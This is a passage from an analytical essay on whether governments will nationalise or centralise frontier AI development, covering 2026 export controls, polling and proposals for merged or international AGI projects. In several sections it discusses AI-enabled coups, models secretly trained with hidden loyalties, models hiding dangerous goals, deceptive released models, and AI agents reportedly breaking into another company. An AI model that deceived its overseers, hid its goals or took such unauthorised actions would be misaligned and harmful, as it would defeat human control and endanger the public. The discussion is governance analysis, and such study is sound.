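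The dispute made people in the industry talk openly about nationalisation. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military, warning that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalisation if it took away people's office jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. Sam Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

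One reason is that Altman's own company, OpenAI, agreed to supply its models for classified work as the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The Pentagon had little reason to command one developer while a competitor was willing to sell it something similar. This is some of the best evidence against early nationalisation, but it applies only while the leading projects have similar capabilities. If one project pulled far ahead and then refused a military request, officials could not buy a comparable model elsewhere.

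### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Anyway, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Under export-control rules, giving technology to a foreigner already in the country can count as an export. The department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

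The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic took them offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. The department was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner" had told the government about it, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. If so, the warning came from a company that owns close to 11% of Anthropic and rents it computers. Anthropic thought the government had overestimated the problem.

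On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Even then, Mythos 5 was available again only to a vetted group of US organisations. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government.

Lutnick therefore took a leading company's best product off the market within hours, without a new law, a court order or the Defense Production Act. None of the investors, suppliers and customers listed in the previous section has that much power over Anthropic. But the order didn't let him choose what Anthropic would train next, and the company's American researchers could still use both models to build better ones. A longer suspension might have slowed research, since it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

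The government then influenced OpenAI without issuing an order. At the government's request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman accepted the case for thorough safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". He may have found it hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic.

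### Missions, accords and task forces

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is a Department of Energy programme that uses AI, government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers for scientific research. Joel Thayer writes in Townhall that developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it. Anthropic pays slightly more than that every two months to rent SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, at $1.25 billion a month. In 1944, the Manhattan Project used a share of US GDP that would be about $125 billion a year today. Genesis brings AI companies into government science, but it isn't meant to build superintelligence and doesn't have the money to do so.

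Private investors have weakened one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for expecting government control. He expected Congress to pay for the chips and power stations because they would cost trillions of dollars. But Anthropic alone has $895 billion in obligations and planned investments, which it intends to pay for with revenue and investors' money. The government may still want control, but so far no company has had to ask it for this funding.

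On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. On 4 December iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that the independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep to this timetable, outsiders will see more of what happens inside them, but the companies will still make the decisions.

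In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy that "will not function as an AI research laboratory" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon technology official. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report should arrive in February 2027. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force has told laboratories to report incidents.

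Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that the national security agencies would get involved. The word "superintelligence" in the title is weaker evidence, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, whatever kind of AI they mean.

Trump prefers to rely on prosecutors for enforcement. "You know what the guardrail is? The Department of Justice," he told *Time*. The department has since created a Super Intelligence Task Force. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, says its duties include coordinating criminal and civil cases, countering misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can punish a company for breaking the law,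 but usually only after the damage is done, and no federal law yet forbids building an unsafe superintelligence.

### A public share

Trump is more interested in owning shares than in running companies. In 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government has also bought stakes in mining companies and holds a "golden share" in US Steel, as Sen notes in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* A golden share lets its owner veto certain decisions, however small the stake.

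According to Moon (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in July that Altman was proposing that the leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. A source told Reuters the same month that Anthropic had not held talks about giving the government a stake.

TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump gave a flat no when *Time* asked him about nationalising the frontier laboratories. Asked about buying shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. These remarks are consistent with what he did at Intel, though they are not a plan.

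A small government shareholding would probably do little to restrain a project. The government would profit from a rising share price, so it would have the same reason as other investors to dislike a delay, and it would be regulating a company it partly owned. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a limited, non-controlling stake could make AI companies more legitimate, since citizens would share in the profits. He considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun if the word includes public shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on state contracts. That definition is so broad that much of the aircraft industry would have counted as nationalised for decades. But he is right that a government with several of these powers at once can exert more pressure than it could with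 any one of them.

### Calls for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more than 5%, and has proposed a one-time tax of 50% on large AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* quotes Trump as saying in June that he and Sanders had "things that aren't that far apart" on economics. But Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes at Anthropic, so half of the ordinary shares would not give the public control of the company unless Sanders's law changed that as well.

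The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not own. After readers took this for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and he suggested the Defense Production Act as the "lever". The act seems unsuitable. It lets the government direct what a company produces, but the power to requisition property lapsed long ago, and seizure without payment would conflict with the constitution.

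Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes a milder precedent. During the First World War, the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals in Alabama because the United States needed to make material for explosives at home. Henry Ford offered to take them over in 1921. Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that still produces electricity. An AI version might run public data centres alongside private ones. The government wouldn't have to seize anything, but it would have to catch up with companies that have a long head start.

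Most of the pressure in Congress is for limits on AI rather than public ownership. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats that month, as Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks rules on security, whistleblowers or reporting incidents might attract enough support, but public ownership almost certainly wouldn't. Unless Trump changes his mind, Congress is therefore unlikely to nationalise an AI company before his term ends in January 2029.

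### How the Chinese state controls its developers

China's government has wider powers over its AI companies, and courts and legislators constrain it less. Its 2017 development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Developers have to register AI services for the public and pass a security assessment, and the government regulates what content these services may produce. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Aschenbrenner expected an American project to restrict its researchers similarly.

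The Chinese state can gain control through very small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The US government owns nearly 10% of Intel but has no board seat.

Chinese state money is less decisive. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in its November share sale. Local governments, state banks and other funds add to the Chinese total, and Kalash describes the country's AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project. But the government has mostly focused on spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and doesn't commit the state to building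 superintelligence.

The Chinese military uses commercial models too. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official had an interest in making the accusation, but the military is unlikely to ignore models that anyone can download. Military use doesn't show who controls DeepSeek, just as the Pentagon's use of Claude didn't show who controlled Anthropic.

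There is no good public evidence of a central Chinese project. If the government had one, it would probably gather scarce chips in one place, move the best researchers out of competing companies and stop those companies from publishing their models' weights. Instead, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others compete for users and staff, and each needs its own chips. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, which suggests that they valued self-sufficiency more than speed. The proposed export controls on Chinese models may be an early sign of a change, but so far they have a plausible commercial explanation. A secret military programme could exist alongside these companies. If the leadership decided to merge China's developers, it could act much faster than an American president could.

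### What could still bring a takeover

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed. He correctly expected national security officials to become involved, and the government now tests models, controls exports and has an intelligence chief coordinating policy. There is little sign yet of a merger or a single chain of command. One of the shocks he expected seems to have happened without the response he predicted. OpenAI's agents broke into another company by themselves in July 2026, and two months later Trump signed a voluntary agreement.

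Other shocks might have more effect. A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips and make emergency powers easier to justify. Public proof that China had stolen a leading model would also make those powers easier to justify, and Wiblin considers it entirely possible that such a theft has already happened. The government might have the strongest motive to take over if one company automated its research and left its competitors behind, since the government could then no longer buy a similar model elsewhere.

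In that case the government might not have time for a Manhattan Project. The United States took 28 months to go from Einstein's letter to a full-scale effort, and an intelligence explosion could be over in less than half that time. Officials would more likely leave the leading company in place and give it orders. They might put guards around its data centres, keep foreigners away from its models and demand first use of whatever it built. The Fable 5 order shows they can do some of this in an afternoon.

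A government that took over a leading project would also need people who understood the systems. It can seize buildings and chips, but it can't easily force researchers to work for it, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees could jointly threaten to quit. This protects the companies only while they depend on human researchers. Once AI does most of the research, a government could run the project with a few willing staff, so a takeover would become easiest just as superintelligence came within reach.

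## Would one central project be better than several?

Even if a state takeover is unlikely soon, officials may one day have to choose between merging the leading AI companies and regulating them separately. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralisation as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leading one. "Western" mostly means American, because they assume only the United States and China could build AGI soon.

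Davidson and Hadshar looked at how centralisation would affect racing, the theft of models and the concentration of power. They tentatively concluded that it would do more harm than good, and they think nobody should be confident that it would be good.

### Racing at home and with China

A single American project would have no American competitor, so its managers would have less reason to cut safety work. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race one another, and a government could restrain several companies with rules instead of merging them. A merger would therefore help more if those rules would otherwise be weak.

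Merging the American projects could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling American chips might speed up the work and lengthen the US lead. In the racing model described earlier, a longer lead leaves more room for precautions, so going faster now could allow a pause later, when AI systems are passing human level. But a merged project would have more bureaucracy and probably fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. And if a president had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing the project would be politically hard.

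The advantage of a merger could easily disappear if China responds. Suppose American developers need another 24 months to reach AGI and Chinese developers need 30. If a merger makes American work 25% faster, the Americans finish in about 19 months and their lead grows from 6 months to nearly 11. But if China also speeds up by 25%, it finishes in 24 months and the American lead shrinks to less than 5. A Chinese speed-up of about 19% is enough to cancel the benefit. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how strongly China would react and whether it has enough chips to do so.

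### Can competition reward safety?

Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo one another on safety. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that companies might examine competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

One reader told Davidson in the comments that they had seen no such race. The reader said that companies had published safety research, but little of it was useful to competitors' products, and that several developers had no serious safety policy. The reader expected customers to care about alignment roughly as much as a company's environmental record, which has a small effect on what they buy. Davidson answered that customers benefit personally from an AI that doesn't work against them, whereas a company's environmental record makes little difference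 to them.

Later evidence supported the reader's view. After OpenAI released o3, the reader noted that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened his case, though he didn't expect a government project to do much better by default.

OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but users could notice the flattery themselves. A model that was hiding dangerous goals would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers would have no reason to leave. Competition therefore seems able to reward safety only where somebody can check it. In September 2026 OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, which looks like a small case of competition raising safety standards. If those evaluators could publish results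 that were comparable across companies, the companies would have more reason to compete to fix faults that customers can't see.

### One target for thieves or three

A central project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from government agencies. But it might provoke earlier and more determined attacks, before its defences were ready. It could even be easier to infiltrate if it were much larger than the laboratories it replaced, for example if it had 1,000 employees and they had been three laboratories with 100 each.

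Several readers thought a single project would still be much safer, because a thief can choose the worst-defended of several. One gave an example in which a thief has a 50% chance of robbing the central project. If the thief splits the same effort among three companies, the chance of robbing each one might fall to 33%, but the chance of robbing at least one would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three companies to be as safe as the central project, the chance of robbing each one would have to be below about 21%. These figures assume that the three attempts are independent, which they would not be if all three companies used the same flawed security software, because a thief who found the flaw could use it against all of them.

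The authors replied that several projects don't have to be as secure as a single project would be, as long as each is secure enough. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and maybe level five, on the five-level security scale. Stopping the best-equipped states would take about level five, so if the government can provide that level of security to only one project, the case for a merger becomes much stronger.

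Centralisation is also more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China. A criminal gang might give up when the defences improved, but China would have more skill and a stronger motive, especially if the merger had convinced its leaders that AGI was decisive.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentrated power. A merged project would have more resources than any company has now, and it would have no American rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker systems. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than several.

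The most extreme danger is a coup, and *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could make one easier. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A developer could secretly train its models to be loyal to someone, and those models might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help design, until the government and army depended on systems that served someone else. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents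 and design weapons that nobody else could match.

If there were several projects, a rival company with equally good AI could help investigators look for hidden loyalties, and an army could buy from several suppliers instead of depending entirely on one. Companies that compete for customers also have to sell something close to their best models, which makes it harder for a small group to keep a large advantage.

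But several projects also mean several groups of leaders who might try to seize power. Davidson and Hadshar concede that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty. Rival companies offer less protection against a president than against a rogue executive, because a president may be able to give orders to all of them, or find one willing to help.

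The risk of a coup also adds to the risk that AI systems themselves will take control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it with that power, and can't easily have other people supervise it during the coup. If the AI had hidden goals, the coup would give it a chance to act on them. So a project that concentrates power among a few people may also make an AI takeover more likely, even if its safety research is good.

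### What could change the verdict

Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation would be harmful because it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the risk of an AI takeover. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think the US government could regulate American companies and help protect their models without centralising. A central project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Competition between companies is harder to abolish than such checks, since each company has to keep up to survive.

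They list several ways in which they could be wrong:

- Only a central project may be able to get good enough security.
- Regulation may fail to stop harmful racing between American companies.
- China may lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead.
- Someone may design a central project whose leaders can't escape its checks.
- The danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of very destructive technology, may outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

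The last point could change the conclusion by itself. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who puts it at 50% should worry more about whether anyone could control the AI and less about who would.

The doubt about regulation looks stronger after 2026, when the main federal agreement with AI companies was voluntary. But this supports a merger less than it seems to, because the same government would design and run the merged project. As Davidson and Hadshar point out, both arrangements need a competent government to go well. One reader thought this ruled out a merger while Trump was president, predicting that he would put someone in charge who didn't understand the dangers. That is a reason not to merge the companies now, but it doesn't show what a more careful government should do.

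### Every project is another gamble

The main objection in the comments was that each additional project is another chance to build a dangerous system, even without a race. The commenter who raised it compared AI development to drawing balls from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, where more projects mean more draws. The commenter also thought that attack is easier than defence, since people die easily and give in to threats, so one misaligned AI could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent.

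Davidson replied that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable method of alignment, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or proving that safe development can be profitable. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors.

The table shows how much depends on this disagreement. It assumes each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the reader's example figure.

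| Number of projects | Chance of disaster if one misaligned system is enough | Chance of disaster if one aligned system can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 26.5% | Almost zero |

If we don't know which column is right, two projects are safer than one if the chance that a single misaligned system is enough is below 50%. For three projects to be safer than one, that chance has to be below about 35%, and for six, below about 19%. So even someone who accepts much of Davidson's argument should be wary of having many projects. Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

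Independence is a strong assumption here too, because companies use similar methods and may make the same mistake. If they always succeeded or failed together, the number of projects wouldn't matter for alignment. The balance may also change as AI improves. Davidson expects good projects to help more than bad ones hurt over the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once a superhuman AI can design weapons that could end civilisation.

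### Would a merger slow everything down?

Another reader thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important effect of centralisation: it would probably slow progress a great deal. The Manhattan Project seems a weak counterexample, because there was hardly any other Western work on a bomb for it to replace. The reader preferred the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, but then supporters of the tokamak design won most of the government funding, and progress became very slow. Others disagreed, arguing that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics.

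AI today is more like fusion in the 1960s than the atomic bomb in 1941, because several well-funded projects already exist and could be merged. But a merger would also pool their chips, and one commenter suggested that a monopoly could spend more on development by charging high prices and paying researchers less. It is therefore unclear whether merging the projects would speed up the work or slow it down.

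People who want more time for alignment research might welcome a merger that slowed development. Davidson dislikes this argument, because bureaucracy would slow useful safety work as well as dangerous work. Delay would also do less good if China kept going at the same speed. A merger might still make a deliberate pause easier, since fewer people would have to agree to it.

### Safeguards for a central project

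If the government merged the companies, the details of the new project could matter more than the decision to merge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* offers a fairly complete plan for making a merger safer, but takes no position on whether merging is wise.

The plan starts with the technical staff, who are most likely to notice danger. Any of them could halt a training run, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line. They would do this through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not fall for its arguments. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve them.

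A board of technical experts would then decide whether the work could continue. Congress would give the board legal authority, which the scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb lacked. The project would have to present a safety case before it began training a model, after the first stage of training, before it used the model internally, and whenever it gave the model new permissions. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The project would have to stop if researchers couldn't show that the next step was safe, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

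Separate teams would check whether the project followed its own rules and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The people who estimate risk would be kept apart from those who manage it, because managers under pressure to beat China might be tempted to lower the estimate.

One advantage of a central project is that its leaders could set a single threshold for stopping without worrying that a less careful American company would ignore it. But nobody yet knows how to write a reliable safety case for AI systems much more capable than today's, so long pauses are likely. The plan allows for them, but a president who had created the project to win a race might not accept them.

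The plan also leaves out most of the problem of concentrated power. It calls for a response to internal power grabs, but the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, not how the government used it. An AI that perfectly obeyed a president who wanted to stay in office illegally might pass every test. To prevent this, the board or another independent body would also need the power to check whom the AI obeys.

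### Limiting the leader's advantage

A government could instead keep several projects and stop any one of them from getting too far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest outside oversight of how the leading project trains and uses its AI. They also suggest requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that customers and critics aren't left with much weaker tools. The leader would also have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power it used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that halves the computation needed for a result doubles the effective computing power of the same chips.

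The rule about weights limits the leader's advantage in capability however fast progress is. If effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, the buyers would start from a model about a year behind the leader's. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times as fast, they would be only about five weeks behind. If the rule instead made the leader sell year-old models, an intelligence explosion would open a huge gap.

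Like open weights, the rule would give the leader less time for caution. Selling weights also creates more copies to steal and more projects that could build something dangerous. The rule would therefore work best alongside a regulator that could halt all the projects at once. The regulator would also have to know about the leader's best internal model, or the company could hide it and sell a much weaker one.

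Davidson has also suggested a compromise in which one central project does all the basic training and safety testing, and at least half a dozen companies adapt its models and sell them. The central project wouldn't be allowed to sell AI services, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices. This would end the American race to train larger models while keeping competition for customers. But the central project would still hold the most capable models and use them for its own research. People planning a coup could break the rule against using them for anything else.

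### One crisis, two arrangements

An example makes the differences between one project and several easier to see. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI, and AI does most of the research there. Tests suggest that the newest model may be hiding its goals, and researchers need four months to find out. Foreign spies are trying to steal the model. The president, who is about to lose an election, demands a version that obeys only him.

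In a merged project with the safeguards described above, an engineer halts the training and the board refuses to restart it. If pooling chips has increased the American lead to eight months, the project can finish its investigation with four months to spare. But if China has merged its own developers and reduced the lead to three months, it will catch up before the investigation ends, and the board will face enormous pressure to restart. The spies have only one set of defences to break, though the project may be the most valuable target in the world. When the president makes his demand, the board can refuse only if the loyal version is technically unsafe. Staff can object, but nobody outside the project has an AI good enough to examine the loyal version.

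Now suppose three companies are within two months of one another. The leader can't stop for four months without losing its lead. If a regulator can halt all three, they can investigate together, try different solutions, and still be two months ahead of China. Without such a regulator, the leader will probably cut the investigation short. The spies attack whichever company has the worst security. The president needs only one company to agree to his demand, so the other two may be unable to stop him from getting a loyal AI. But Congress, the courts and the army could use the other companies' models to detect and resist what he was doing.

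The merged project handles the warning better if China doesn't react strongly. The three companies offer more protection against the president, but only if their models stay comparable and a regulator can make them all stop. Some readers objected that a regulator with that much power would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed because he uses "centralisation" only for a single project that does all the basic training. The distinction matters because a regulator that can forbid a training run still has no superhuman AI of its own to misuse.

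Two or three projects under such a regulator therefore seem better than either a merger or the voluntary rules of 2026. This judgement depends on each project having good enough security. If the government could protect only one project from China, Chinese intelligence might steal the work of the other two.

### An international project

Several countries could share a central project. The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes one run by a group of democracies in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants the project to have a temporary monopoly on AGI so that its developers can slow down at dangerous moments, but he doesn't want any single country to control superintelligence. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

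The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, but chose to share it, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964. Members paid for the system and shared the returns, while an American company, COMSAT, managed it and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in time to broadcast the moon landing in 1969.

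The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so it had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members couldn't agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

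MacAskill's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important for making chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project unless the project gave permission. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

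The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other investors. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Decisions about the AI's basic goals, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

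The requirement for two thirds of the votes may not restrain the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, enough to meet the requirement alone. The only check left would be the other requirement, under which the United States would need at least five of the eight other founders to agree. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes only the two-thirds requirement. To restrain the United States, the treaty would have to include the requirement about founders too.

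MacAskill adds physical checks in case the United States breaks the rules. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the group. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. A commenter discussing *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, while an AGI project would have to keep much more secret.

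It is hard to see why the United States would accept all this. MacAskill answers that it would still control most decisions, share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Sharing the cost matters less now that private investors pay for so much. But the US government gave its allies a good reason to want a vote when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

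MacAskill admits that many of the threats seem unlikely now. He thinks governments would take them more seriously if they believed an intelligence explosion was close, but he doesn't expect American leaders to believe this. A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it is less feasible, partly because the Security Council could block it. A coalition without China could leave the most dangerous race in place.

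He favours his plan only tentatively and has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion will be fairly mild and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He also worries that an international project would be slow and badly run, and would concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

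Intelsat's founders reached their first agreement quickly by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's satellites could serve only countries with ground stations, so the United States still needed other governments' cooperation when it gave up its majority. It might not need their cooperation after building superintelligence.

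## How do citizens react, and can they affect who builds it?

MacAskill's treaty would give votes to governments, so citizens could influence his international project only through their own leaders. Americans currently have the best chance of influencing the leading developers, because most of them are American companies. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to be slower and safer, but how many want it to stop depends on the question asked.

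### Two claims about September 2026

Joel Thayer writes in Townhall that a majority in one September poll, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. He writes that 63% in another poll believed the technology could destroy humanity. He doesn't name either pollster.

The 63% comes from a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), the firm questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Thayer's figure correctly adds these three groups, but someone who sees a moderate risk may still expect humanity to survive.

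The same survey found no majority for a pause. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that, given two options, 48% said AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said they should continue because advanced AI could bring major benefits. Trump voters preferred a pause by only 44% to 40%.

A poll by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, fits Thayer's description better. Earlier that month, the firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill had the support of 68% of respondents, including 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The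 firm presented the two measures as one proposal, so the results don't show how many people wanted only one of them.

### How wording changes the answer

When polls offer both options, more people choose to slow AI down than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The table adds a Reuters/Ipsos survey from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, an AP-NORC survey from Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an online poll called *Trump and AI* (2026). Most of the questions in the table are shortened.

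| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, early September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
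| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, published October | Adults nationwide | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

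The bill got 20 points more support than Politico's pause, perhaps because the bill's pause would end once there were rules. To choose Politico's pause, people had to agree that AI was already good enough, and someone hoping for better medicines might disagree.

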